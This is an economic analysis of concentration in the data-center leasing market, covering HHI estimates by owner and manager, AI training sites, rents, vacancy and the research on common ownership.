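The Commission had in mind customers who keep their own servers near their staff. Oracle's computers at Abilene, about 270 kilometers west of Dallas, are instead used to train AI models. Training can take weeks, and it makes little difference whether the people who will use the model are nearby.

The 50-kilometer rule defines too small a market for Abilene, because OpenAI can choose among landlords outside the city. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and sent the additional capacity, about 900 megawatts, to other locations. Under the rule, the joint venture that owns the Abilene buildings looks like a local monopolist among landlords of large AI sites if only running capacity counts. It has 824 megawatts running there, while the campus Vantage is building just across the county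 line had none when the article described it, though 2 gigawatts are projected there by the end of 2028.

Construction is also moving away from the established cities. Batson's *North America Data Center Report* (2026), written for the property firm JLL, found that 64 percent of the capacity under construction was in "frontier markets" such as West Texas, Tennessee and Wisconsin. The market for large AI training sites is therefore probably national or wider.

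Some hyperscale demand remains local, however. Cloud companies group their data centers into regions made up of separate sites, called availability zones, that must be close enough to copy data between them almost instantly. Batson describes New Albany, outside Columbus, Ohio, as an established availability zone, where land sells for more than $350,000 an acre on average even though power is short. A cloud company adding to its Columbus region can't use a cheaper building in Wyoming. The same landlord may therefore compete locally for some leases and nationally for others.

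A tenant's deadline can further reduce the number of landlords it can choose from. Batson reports that a grid connection takes an average of four years or longer across much of North America. An AI company that needs 200 megawatts within 18 months can only choose among landlords who already have the power or will have it soon. No public source counts those landlords, and there may be far fewer of them than any list of owners suggests.

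### Whether self-build belongs in the market

To test a proposed market, competition authorities often ask what would happen if all its landlords together raised rents by about 5 percent. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would build their own data centers instead, the proposed market is too narrow and should include self-built data centers.

The hospital won't build a data center to escape a 5 percent increase, so the Commission's exclusion of in-house sites makes sense for it. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft are more able to build their own. They own 20 gigawatts of data centers in North America, according to Batson, slightly more than the 19 gigawatts that landlords lease out, and they have the staff, money and land to build more. Because they would have to wait for power, building is a good alternative to a lease that starts in 2030 but a poor one to a lease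 that starts next spring.

US agencies can define a market around a group of customers if sellers can charge that group a different price. Data centers fit this approach because landlords negotiate large leases one at a time. Hyperscalers and smaller customers would then be in separate markets, and only the hyperscaler market would include some allowance for self-build.

Adding the hyperscalers' existing buildings to the total is a crude way to account for self-build. Amazon's existing data centers are already in use, and it doesn't rent out empty halls to Google. Its ability to build more limits what landlords can charge, but existing megawatts don't measure that ability. The calculation below therefore covers only landlords at first, then adds self-build to show how much difference it makes.

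### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all the firms in a market. Four firms with 25 percent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. One firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent give 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. Both markets have four firms, but the second scores higher because squaring gives large shares much more weight. A market with only one firm scores 100² = 10,000.

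Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the example, that number is four for the first market and about 1.9 for the second.

When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. A merger of two firms with 10 percent each raises it by 200 points.

Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The Justice Department calls markets between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The merging companies can try to rebut that presumption.

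These levels are policy choices. From 2010 until the 2023 revision, the agencies called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. The Trump administration kept the 2023 version, but as of October 2025 it was unclear how much its officials would rely on it, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025).

### A worked example: 17 US landlords

ABI Research's list of the 25 largest US data-center companies includes five hyperscalers (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), the neocloud CoreWeave, and two companies that started in cryptocurrency mining, Hut 8 and Cipher Mining. The other 17 are landlords, with a combined 7,423 megawatts.

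| Landlord | Active capacity, MW | Share, % | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix | 995 | 13.4 | 179.7 |
| QTS | 811 | 10.9 | 119.4 |
| Digital Realty | 686 | 9.2 | 85.4 |
| CyrusOne | 674 | 9.1 | 82.4 |
| Aligned | 548 | 7.4 | 54.5 |
| DataBank | 544 | 7.3 | 53.7 |
| Switch | 445 | 6.0 | 35.9 |
| STACK | 410 | 5.5 | 30.5 |
| CoreSite | 331 | 4.5 | 19.9 |
| NTT | 322 | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| Vantage | 314 | 4.2 | 17.9 |
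| CloudHQ | 260 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| Iron Mountain | 233 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Centersquare | 229 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Flexential | 228 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| Sabey | 210 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| TierPoint | 183 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| **Total** | **7,423** | **100** | **753** |

The HHI by operator is 753, equivalent to about 13 equal landlords.

Grouping the landlords by manager raises the HHI from 753 to 1,088. BlackRock has a say over both CyrusOne and Aligned, which together have 1,222 megawatts, or 16.5 percent of the total. Counting them as one firm adds 2 × 9.08 × 7.38 = 134 points. DigitalBridge has DataBank, Switch and Vantage, which together have 1,303 megawatts, or 17.6 percent. Combining those three adds 201 points.

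| Who counts as the owner | HHI | Equivalent number of equal landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator separately | 753 | 13.3 |
| 2020 owners, with 2025 capacities | 815 | 12.3 |
| Today's managers, CyrusOne under KKR | 954 | 10.5 |
| Today's managers, CyrusOne under BlackRock | 1,088 | 9.2 |

KKR controls no other landlord on the list, so assigning CyrusOne to KKR gives the same result as listing it as a separate joint company. The better estimate is therefore 954 if KKR can stop BlackRock from running CyrusOne and Aligned as one business, and 1,088 if it can't.

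In 2020, DigitalBridge, then still called Colony Capital, already had DataBank and Vantage. Combining those two adds 62 points to the operator-level HHI of 753, which gives 815. Ownership changes since then have raised the HHI by between 139 and 273 points. DigitalBridge's purchase of Switch in 2022 added 139 points, and BlackRock's purchases of GIP and Aligned account for the other 134 in the higher figure.

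Blackstone's purchase of QTS and the 2022 purchase of CyrusOne by KKR and GIP did not raise the HHI. Both deals moved a large company from the stock market into private funds, but the buyers had no other landlord on the list to combine it with. Private equity can therefore buy most of an industry without making it more concentrated, as long as each manager buys only one company.

The calculation behind the 273-point rise gives every landlord its 2025 capacity, to separate the effect of changes in ownership from the effect of some landlords growing faster than others. It therefore does not show how concentrated the market was in 2020. Calculating the HHI for that year would require 2020 capacities, measured in the same way.

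The 139-point rise also depends on whether DigitalBridge can make its three platforms act together. If the co-owners of Switch can stop it from competing less aggressively to help Vantage, the three platforms should be counted separately, and the rise disappears.

Both 954 and 1,088 are far below 1,800. By the second figure, the industry has gone from unconcentrated to moderately concentrated since 2020. The list is national, though, so it would be a reasonable guide for an AI company that can build anywhere but a poor one for a cloud company expanding in Columbus.

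### Capacity added since the list

The list covers 2025, and QTS has grown quickly since. Epoch AI estimates that QTS's three AI sites near Richmond, Virginia, have 238, 180 and 144 megawatts running (*QTS Richmond 1*, *QTS Richmond 2* and *QTS Richmond 3*). A fourth site, which Microsoft rents outside Atlanta, has 636. The four total 1,198 megawatts, more than the 811 ABI Research gives for all 33 of QTS's US data centers.

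QTS has at least 1,198 megawatts if all of that capacity is already in the 811, and 2,009 if none of it is. Abilene is also missing from the 17 landlords. Adding its 824 megawatts to Blue Owl, which already has STACK, gives an HHI by manager of 1,090 to 1,200. Blackstone's share rises from 11 percent to between 14 and 21 percent, which would probably make it the largest landlord in the country.

These figures are rough because they assume no growth by any other landlord and count a shared site as Blue Owl's. Epoch AI also expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time, so the Atlanta site could easily have 500 megawatts or 800. But even a large increase in Blackstone's capacity would leave the national HHI well below 1,800, because the rest of the country's capacity is spread across so many landlords.

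Batson counts 35 gigawatts under construction in North America. Nearly 60 percent of that, about 21 gigawatts, is for lease, which is more than all existing leased capacity. Nobody has published each landlord's share of this new capacity, so today's percentages are a weak guide to 2028.

### Which total to divide by

The five managers' platforms on ABI Research's list have 3,565 megawatts, counting CyrusOne once. The percentage this represents depends almost entirely on the total.

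| Divided by | Total, MW | Five managers' share |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 landlords | 7,423 | 48% |
| The 17 landlords plus all capacity outside the top 25 | 10,539 | 34% |
| All leased capacity in North America (JLL) | 19,000 | 19% |
| All US capacity (ABI Research) | 17,200 | 21% |
| All capacity in North America (JLL) | 39,000 | 9% |

Five firms control nearly half of the capacity of the largest US landlords but less than a tenth of North America's data centers. These figures could support opposite arguments about concentration, and neither is a good measure of it for a typical tenant.

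The 48 percent is too high because it leaves out small landlords. ABI Research counts 17,200 megawatts in the US, of which its top 25 companies have 14,084. The other 3,116 belong to companies too small for the list. If all of those companies are landlords, the five managers' share of the US colocation market falls to 34 percent. Some of them probably run data centers only for themselves, which would push the share back up. Counting Compass and Yondr, two of the five managers' platforms that didn't make the list, would also raise it. Each must have less than the 183 megawatts of TierPoint, the smallest company on the list, so together they can't raise the share from 34 percent to more than 37.

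Including all 3,116 megawatts owned by small landlords also lowers the HHI by manager, from 1,088 to between 540 and 590, depending on how large the unlisted companies are. Adding the hyperscalers' own sites to the market gives about 530. Amazon is then the largest owner in the country, with 13 percent, ahead of DigitalBridge with about 8 percent and BlackRock with 7 percent.

### Why the two totals differ

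JLL's total is more than twice ABI Research's, and capacity that hyperscalers own accounts for at least half of the difference. Hyperscalers own 20 of JLL's 39 gigawatts. The five hyperscalers on ABI Research's list have 6 gigawatts, and the figure would be only 9 even if every company it doesn't list were a hyperscaler. ABI Research also reports that Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts in 2025, more than the 2.3 gigawatts it gives Amazon for the entire US. The 3.8 gigawatts may cover the whole world or measure power differently, but the gap suggests that ABI Research's US list misses some hyperscale capacity.

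JLL also changed its method in its latest report, adding hyperscalers' own buildings and more than 40 markets. Its totals are therefore much larger than in earlier editions, and comparing the new totals with the old ones would overstate growth.

Geography explains little of the gap between the JLL and ABI Research counts. JLL also covers Canada, but the only Canadian market on its map is Toronto, with 451 megawatts. Timing could explain more, because JLL counted capacity at the end of 2025, a year in which 9 gigawatts opened, and ABI Research doesn't give the month of its count. But even without those 9 gigawatts, JLL's total would be 30 gigawatts, well above ABI Research's 17.2.

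The 9 percent in the table therefore mixes two methods, because ABI Research measured the five managers' platforms and JLL measured everything else. JLL's leased total is 1.8 times the largest landlord total consistent with ABI Research's count. If ABI Research missed the same proportion of the five managers' capacity, their platforms would have about 6,400 megawatts by JLL's method, or 16 percent of the 39 gigawatts. That assumption is hard to check, but a range of 9 to 16 percent reflects the uncertainty better than 9 percent alone.

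### The world total

No public source lists the world's landlords by megawatts, so a world HHI is impossible to calculate. Two published breakdowns are enough to put a limit on how much landlords own in total. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) divides the world's capacity among hyperscalers, other colocation customers and companies that run data centers on their own premises. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* gives the split between owned and leased hyperscale capacity.

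| Share of world capacity, % | 2018 | 2025 | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, in their own buildings | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| Hyperscalers, in leased buildings | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| Other colocation | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Companies' own premises | 56 | 32 | 19 |
| **Landlords (leased plus other colocation)** | **32** | **42** | **41** |

Landlords therefore have about two fifths of the world's capacity. Synergy says in its announcement that hyperscalers own "almost 60%" of the capacity they use, but the figures in CRN imply 54 percent. Using 60 percent would lower the landlords' share from 42 to 39 percent, which is still about two fifths.

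Asset managers must have less than that, because landlords also include listed companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty, telecom companies such as NTT, and private developers. If the five managers' share of landlord capacity worldwide matched their American share of 34 to 48 percent, they would control 14 to 20 percent of the world's data-center capacity. That estimate is probably too high, since it assumes they have as large a share in countries such as China as they do in the United States.

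The limit has exceptions, because an asset manager can own a building that appears to belong to a hyperscaler. Blue Owl and Meta, for example, set up a $30 billion joint venture in 2025, which Batson describes as "uniquely structured". If such deals become common, some of the 26 percent in the top row will belong to funds.

Landlords' share of the world's capacity grew by ten percentage points between 2018 and 2025, and Synergy expects it to stay about the same until 2031. Their capacity should still grow, because Synergy also expects total capacity to rise rapidly. If the forecast is right, any further concentration will have to come from some landlords buying others or building faster than the rest.

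### Shares in a single city

The European Commission's definition calls for market shares within 50 kilometers of a city center, but those figures aren't public. JLL puts Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, at 6,315 megawatts but doesn't divide that figure among landlords, or even between landlords and hyperscalers. ABI Research doesn't break down the capacity of the companies it covers by state.

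Synergy says it tracks more than 320 colocation companies every quarter and can break capacity down by metropolitan area, but it sells that research to subscribers. A regulator could buy the research or order the companies to provide their own figures.

Without local ownership figures, the best available method is to estimate how much capacity a landlord would need to hold 30 percent of the landlord-owned total in Northern Virginia. If landlords own the same proportion of capacity there as in North America, 19 gigawatts out of 39, they have about 3,080 megawatts, and a 30 percent share is 923. Blackstone would fall short, because its company QTS has only 811 megawatts in the whole country on ABI Research's list. To reach 30 percent, BlackRock would need three quarters of its US capacity to be in Northern Virginia, and DigitalBridge would need 71 percent.

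That seems to rule out a dominant landlord, but it may not hold if ABI Research undercounts by the factor of 1.8 described above. In that case, BlackRock would need only 42 percent of its capacity in this market to hold a 30 percent share, and DigitalBridge would need 39 percent. Blackstone would need 63 percent, which is unlikely because QTS has large sites in Georgia and elsewhere. The public figures are not enough to determine whether any manager has 30 percent of the most important market.

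The choice of boundary would also affect the result. A circle with a 50-kilometer radius around Washington includes Ashburn, Sterling and Manassas, where most of the region's data centers are, but excludes Culpeper, about 95 kilometers away, where CloudHQ and DataBank are building. If tenants treat Culpeper as a substitute for Ashburn, the 50-kilometer rule overstates how concentrated the region will become.

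Columbus is the only city for which JLL separates landlords from hyperscalers. Hyperscalers own 2,622 of its 3,541 megawatts, and landlords lease out the other 919, or 26 percent. A study that counted the data centers hyperscalers build for themselves would therefore make landlords look unimportant there. If the study left those data centers out, its result would depend on who owns the 919 megawatts, which JLL doesn't report.

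Columbus also shows how quickly such shares go out of date. Landlords there opened more than 400 megawatts in the second half of 2025, nearly doubling the leased stock. If one company built most of it, the market could have gone from several landlords of similar size in June to one clear leader by December.

The number of data centers a company has is a poor guide to its capacity. DataBank has 74 in the US and Aligned has 15, yet their capacities are 544 and 548 megawatts. The free maps that researchers might use also need checking. *Map & projects*, a directory of 1,544 US facilities drawn from the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, lists 343 in Virginia, but it also includes a "Chick-fil-A Hiring Center" in Michigan.

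Records are thinner still outside the United States. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 data-center projects in other countries. They found no operator for 53 percent of the projects, which accounted for 36 percent of the money invested. Their data ended in the third quarter of 2024 and included planned projects, some of which may not have chosen an operator yet. An owner is usually harder to find than an operator, so a worldwide ranking of owners from public sources would have even larger gaps.

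### Who owns the largest AI sites

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list of AI data centers. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computers. Epoch AI defines the list's "Owner" column as the owner of the chips, who isn't necessarily the owner or operator of the building, so identifying the landlord requires other evidence.

| Site | Power for computers, MW | Owner of the chips | Owner of the buildings |
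|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | SpaceXAI | No outside landlord known |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Amazon | No outside landlord known |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Oracle | Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | Meta | No outside landlord known |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | Microsoft | QTS (Blackstone) |

The power figures and the chip owners come from Epoch AI. Asset managers have a stake in the buildings at two of the five largest sites. Those two sites have 1,460 of the five sites' 4,419 megawatts, or a third. No one has reported that asset managers own either of the two largest. The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle.

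The Atlanta site shows how much work it can take to fill in a single entry in the last column. Microsoft announced the site under its own name. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution traced it to Blackstone through an open-records request, which showed that the only suitable site in Fayetteville with permission for data-center occupancy was on QTS's 615-acre campus (*Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus*, 2025). QTS told the newspaper that it doesn't disclose its customers, and the county development authority declined to comment. Epoch AI now lists QTS as the builder and Microsoft as the tenant.

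Abilene appears under two names, and neither is the landlord's. Epoch AI lists it under Oracle, and the directory Baxtel files it under OpenAI.

QTS's four running sites account for 7.6 percent of the power on Epoch AI's list, and Abilene accounts for another 5.2 percent. Asset managers therefore have a stake in the buildings behind at least about 13 percent of the power. The true figure is probably higher, since no one has published the landlords of all 99 sites. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at QTS's three Richmond sites, so the tenants there aren't publicly known.

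The list is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 megawatts when finished, with a lower threshold outside the US. Smaller sites are harder to find. Landlords may well own a larger share of those, because a company that needs 20 megawatts has less reason to build its own, but there are no figures to confirm this.

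Planned sites will increase asset managers' ownership of data centers. QTS is building 304 megawatts at Eagle Mountain, Utah, possibly for Meta, according to Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain*. Blue Owl has a joint venture with Meta for Hyperion, in Louisiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Hyperion will reach 1,632 megawatts in 2028, making it the fourth largest planned site. Vantage's campus near Abilene would add 2 gigawatts to the 314 megawatts the company had running in the US in 2025. If Vantage finishes the campus on time, it will make up more of DigitalBridge's share of US landlord capacity than everything DigitalBridge runs today.

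## Testing whether tenants have lost bargaining power

A tenant's bargaining power depends on how many landlords will bid for its lease, which national market shares don't measure. A company that needs 100 megawatts near Columbus by 2028 might get offers from only three of the 17 big US landlords, and its rent depends on how hard those three compete. An asset manager that controls two of them can raise the rent even if its national share is small. Even a large share gives a manager no such power if its landlords never bid for the same tenants.

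### An auction for 100 megawatts

Landlords quote rent per kilowatt of power per month. Suppose landlord A needs at least $120 to cover its costs and earn an acceptable return, B needs $125, and C, whose site is more expensive to develop, needs $140. The tenant asks each landlord to beat the others' offers. C drops out when the price falls below $140, and B when it falls below $125. A wins at about $125, which comes to $150 million a year for 100 megawatts (100,000 kilowatts). A would have accepted $120, but after B drops out, A has no competitor left to undercut.

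Now suppose one asset manager buys both A and B. The manager has no reason to let them bid against each other, so C is the only rival, and A can win by bidding just under $140. The tenant pays $15 more per kilowatt each month, or $18 million a year, for the same building.

| Situation | Rent per kW a month | Rent per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate owners | $125 | $150 million | – |
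| One owner of A and B | $140 | $168 million | $18 million |
| One owner of A and B, but the tenant can build for $130 | $130 | $156 million | $6 million |
| One owner of A and C | $125 | $150 million | None |
| Three separate owners, but B has no space left | $140 | $168 million | $18 million |

The tenant's ability to build its own data center limits the increase. If it can build an equivalent one for $130 per kilowatt a month, it will not pay A more than that, and the increase shrinks to $5.

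Buying A and C has no effect, because B still sets the price. The effect depends on whether the common owner controls the two best offers for a particular lease, which can differ from one lease to the next. BlackRock's influence over CyrusOne and Aligned could therefore raise the rent for a tenant whose two best offers come from those companies, but it changes little for most other tenants.

KKR's stake in CyrusOne is also a weak safeguard here. If CyrusOne is A and Aligned is B, Aligned was going to lose the lease anyway, so its investors give up nothing if it stops bidding early. KKR collects half of CyrusOne's extra rent, assuming equal stakes, and would object only to a plan that made CyrusOne lose leases it could have won. The law may be a stronger deterrent, since companies with different investors could be committing illegal bid-rigging if they agree on their bids.

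The evidence is hard to interpret because, as the last row of the table shows, the rent rises to $140 both when A and B share an owner and when B has run out of space. A tenant that sees only the price can't tell which has happened.

### Rents and vacancy

The published figures point to a landlord's market. In mid-2026, according to the property firm JLL, vacancy in North America had been 1 percent for three years, 95 percent of the 66 gigawatts under construction had tenants or owner-occupiers, and rents had risen nearly 70 percent since 2020 (summarized in Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). CBRE (2026), a rival firm, covers only leased space in eight large markets. It found that in the first half of 2026 vacancy was 1.4 percent, tenants had signed up for 80.4 percent of the space under construction, and asking rents had risen for every size of lease.

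JLL's percentages make the market look tighter partly because they include buildings that hyperscalers own, which never have space on offer to tenants. Of the 66 gigawatts under construction, 28 are for hyperscalers' own use. If all 3.3 gigawatts of uncommitted capacity are in the remaining 38, then tenants have signed for about 91 percent of the space being built for lease, which is still very high.

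CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists the free space in each of the eight markets, which adds up to 148 megawatts. Dallas has the most, with 39.6 megawatts, and no market has enough for the tenant in the auction. Landlords competing for a lease of that size are therefore offering buildings that don't exist yet. Steele reports that most tenants who sign now are contracting for delivery in 2028.

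Existing tenants face the increase when their leases end. Suppose a company signed in 2020 at $100 per kilowatt, with the rent rising 3 percent a year. By 2026 it pays about $119, and a new lease at market rates would cost about $170. *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Digital Realty, a listed landlord, re-signed large leases at rents 66.7 percent higher. Most new leases include yearly increases of 3 percent or more and "little to no concessions", according to JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive* (2026).

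This evidence has two limits. JLL and CBRE earn fees from arranging leases and sales, so they have some interest in persuading tenants to sign early. CBRE's rents and those in JLL's mid-2025 report are asking rents, which landlords quote before negotiation. A 300-megawatt lease between QTS and Microsoft is a private contract, and its rent might be well below any published average.

### Telling scarcity from market power

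Rents have risen as vacancy has fallen. Vacancy in leased data centers fell from nearly 10 percent at the start of the decade to 2.3 percent by mid-2025, according to Batson. Gordon Dolven, CBRE's head of Americas data center research, told Channel Dive (2026) that rents and vacancy have been "perfectly inversely correlated" in the firm's reports for the last few years. Scarcity would produce that pattern, but so could landlords deliberately building less than tenants want.

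If landlords were holding back supply, halls would stand empty while their owners waited for better offers, or construction would slow as rents rose. Neither is happening in CBRE's eight markets, where only 148 megawatts are vacant and capacity under construction grew by about a quarter in the first half of 2026. Landlords could still hold back supply by not building on land that already has a power connection, but there is no public count of such sites.

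The link between vacancy and rent is much weaker across cities than over time. CBRE's two publications together give vacant space and the change in asking rents for blocks over 10 megawatts in six markets.

| Market | Free space, MW | Vacancy, % | Change in asking rent, first half of 2026, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York area | 13.7 | 7.2 | +19 |
| Atlanta | 29.5 | 1.6 | +14.5 |
| Chicago | 20.0 | 2.2 | +9.7 |
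| Northern Virginia | 10.8 | 0.2 | +1.5 |
| Silicon Valley | 21.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

New York had the highest vacancy and the fastest increase in asking rents, while Northern Virginia, with almost no vacancy, had one of the smallest increases. CBRE attributes the flat rents in the tightest markets to a lack of deals. That is plausible, because a quoted rent for a 10-megawatt block means little in Hillsboro, where only 1.1 megawatts are available. For the same reason, six months of asking rents can't show whether scarcity or ownership sets the price in any one city.

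Costs have also been rising, which alone could raise rents by as much as common control did in the auction. JLL's *Global Data Centers Outlook 2026* (2026) values 100 gigawatts of new data centers at $1.2 trillion, or $12 million per megawatt. A building worth that much must earn $70 per kilowatt a month after expenses to return 7 percent a year. At $15 million per megawatt, the price Blackstone's listed trust assumes, it must earn $87.50. The $17.50 difference is slightly more than the $15 that the owner of A and B could add.

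Rising interest rates have the same effect. Global Data Center Hub reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.19 percent in early January 2026 to 5.29 percent at the end of September. If landlords now want a return 1.1 points higher too, the rent on a building that costs $15 million per megawatt must rise by $13.75 per kilowatt a month. To measure market power, researchers would first have to subtract both effects, and a consistent series of building costs to compare with rents is hard to find.

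Supply also depends on residents and local officials. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that projects worth an estimated $64 billion stopped in the third quarter of 2026. At JLL's $12 million per megawatt, that would be more than 5 gigawatts, or less if the total includes chips. CBRE describes local opposition and zoning delays as a constraint comparable to power. When residents block a new campus, rents rise for the tenants who would have used it, whoever owns the remaining data centers.

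A better test is whether rents rise as quickly where ownership is more dispersed. Local ownership shares aren't public, so the next best comparison is with landlords that no asset manager controls. Digital Realty, whose renewal rents rose by two thirds, has about 9 percent of the big landlords' US capacity. Equinix (2026), the largest of those landlords on 2025 figures, reported "strengthening pricing" in its third quarter. Rents are therefore rising for listed companies as well as for the funds' platforms, as they would in a general shortage. This isn't conclusive, because an independent landlord can also charge more once its strongest rivals stop competing with each other.

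The most direct test would check whether managers with several platforms charge more than managers with one. It would compare leases of similar size signed in the same city and year, and check whether rents rose faster after July 2026 in cities where both CyrusOne and Aligned have space than in cities where only one of them does. Nobody has published such a comparison, and rents for individual leases are confidential. Brokers who run tenants' searches know the runner-up for each lease, which is the fact that matters most in the auction, and a regulator could order them to hand over their records.

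Andrew Batson, who leads JLL's data-center research, says in the company's mid-2026 announcement that near-zero vacancy would normally send prices soaring, but that the main restraint on rents is developers "pricing new product competitively" to sign tenants years in advance. Developers have a strong reason to do this, since lenders usually want signed leases before they finance construction. If Batson is right, A and B are still bidding against each other, at least for buildings that haven't been built yet. He is well informed, but he gives no figures that would let an outsider check his explanation.

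On balance, this evidence suggests that scarcity is the main cause of higher rents. Rents began rising before BlackRock had a say over any of these platforms, national ownership is only moderately concentrated, and listed landlords have raised rents too. Common control could still have had a smaller effect on particular leases, which averages would hide.

### What economists know about common ownership

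Most research on investors who own stakes in competing companies concerns listed shares. In the best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu examined US airlines, whose largest shareholders include the same few fund managers. They compared ticket prices on each route as those managers' holdings changed, and estimated that fares were about 3 to 7 percent higher than if the airlines had had no shareholders in common.

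Their measure extends the HHI, which rises by 2*ab* when companies with shares *a* and *b* merge. A merged firm gives equal weight to the profits of both its businesses, while two companies that share only some of their investors might give each other's profits, say, half the weight of their own. The extended index then rises by *ab*, half as much as in a merger. If CyrusOne and Aligned weighted each other's profits this way, they would add 67 points to the national index, compared with 134 for a full merger. On the airline routes, common ownership added roughly ten times the 200 points that US merger guidelines then treated as presumptively harmful.

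Shared investors might be drawn to airlines whose routes are already profitable, rather than making those routes profitable. To separate the two explanations, Azar and his colleagues looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors, which combined two large sets of airline shares for reasons unrelated to air fares. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

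Other economists reanalyzed the airline data and disagreed. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone argued that the correlation with fares comes from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the index, and not from the investors' holdings. They also found that the result depends on assumptions about who controls an airline during bankruptcy. In a 2017 working paper, Pauline Kennedy and colleagues modeled the airlines' pricing directly and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu have defended their findings. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal and found that a model in which each company maximizes its own profits fitted prices better than one in which companies also consider their shareholders' other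 holdings.

None of these studies covers data centers, and the airline method would be hard to apply to them. The US government publishes a large sample of airline tickets with prices, routes and carriers, but data-center leases are private and every building differs.

The disagreement over airlines also concerns a weaker form of influence than BlackRock has over CyrusOne and Aligned. An index fund can only vote its airline shares, while an infrastructure fund that controls a landlord approves the landlord's large leases and takes a share of its profits. If common ownership raises prices anywhere, it should do so more readily through this kind of control, so doubts about the airline evidence should reassure data-center tenants only a little. Even if common ownership did raise airline fares by 5 percent, no one could use that figure to predict data-center rents.

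Blackstone's position in Digital Realty is closer to the airline case. Blackstone controls QTS, and it agreed to take $2.3 billion of Digital Realty's stock in the Virginia sale, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Digital Realty on Its Purchase of Blackstone Interest* (2026). If that stock were 4 percent of the company, and QTS lost a lease that would have earned $10 million a year to Digital Realty, Blackstone's funds would recover $400,000 a year. That would give Blackstone only a weak reason to stop competing.

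### Tenants who can build for themselves

Hyperscalers account for 59 percent of this year's demand for data centers in North America, according to Steele, and the biggest of them own most of what they use. DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) gives the share of each company's running capacity that it leases:

| Company | Leased share of its running capacity |
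|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 40% |
| Amazon (AWS) | About 30% |
| Google | About 20% |
| Meta | About 12% |
| Oracle, CoreWeave, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | At or near 100% |

For the first four, the realistic row of the auction table is the one with self-build at $130. They have built at enormous scale before, so a landlord who asks for too much can expect to lose the lease. Landlords also have to think about future leases, because a handful of companies will award most of them. The trust that Blackstone listed in May acknowledges this dependence, warning investors in its filing that problems at a few tenants could hurt it, according to CoStar's *Blackstone launches data center REIT during AI boom*.

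Oracle and CoreWeave are in a weaker position. They lease nearly everything, and there is no sign in DC Byte's figures that they have a tested alternative. If the two best offers for one of their leases came from landlords with the same owner, the rent could rise as high as C's $140. Oracle may still get good terms because its leases are long and its orders very large, but these don't give it the option of walking away.

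DC Byte finds that self-built and leased data centers both take about five and a half quarters to go from construction to operation. Landlords that already hold land, permits and above all a grid connection have an advantage before construction starts. Because a tenant that builds its own data center has to wait for power, the $130 cap does not apply to urgent leases. Control over near-term electricity supply is therefore a more likely source of market power than ownership of buildings, and a small developer with one well-placed grid connection could have more market power than Blackstone has in the same city.

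Hyperscalers' leasing gives some support to both views. Over eight years, leasing grew from about a sixth to a third of the space ten large cloud companies use, and it makes up 44 percent of the space committed or under construction for them. If landlords were imposing much harsher terms on these tenants, one might expect the share to fall. But hyperscalers could also be leasing more because landlords hold the power connections, in which case the rising share would be a sign of dependence.

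In Virginia, only 21 percent of the hyperscale pipeline is leased, according to DC Byte's *Trends in Hyperscaler Build Strategies Report* (2026). Asking rents for large blocks in Northern Virginia rose only 1.5 percent in the first half of 2026. CBRE attributes the small increase to a lack of deals, but tenants building their own data centers would also slow rent growth.

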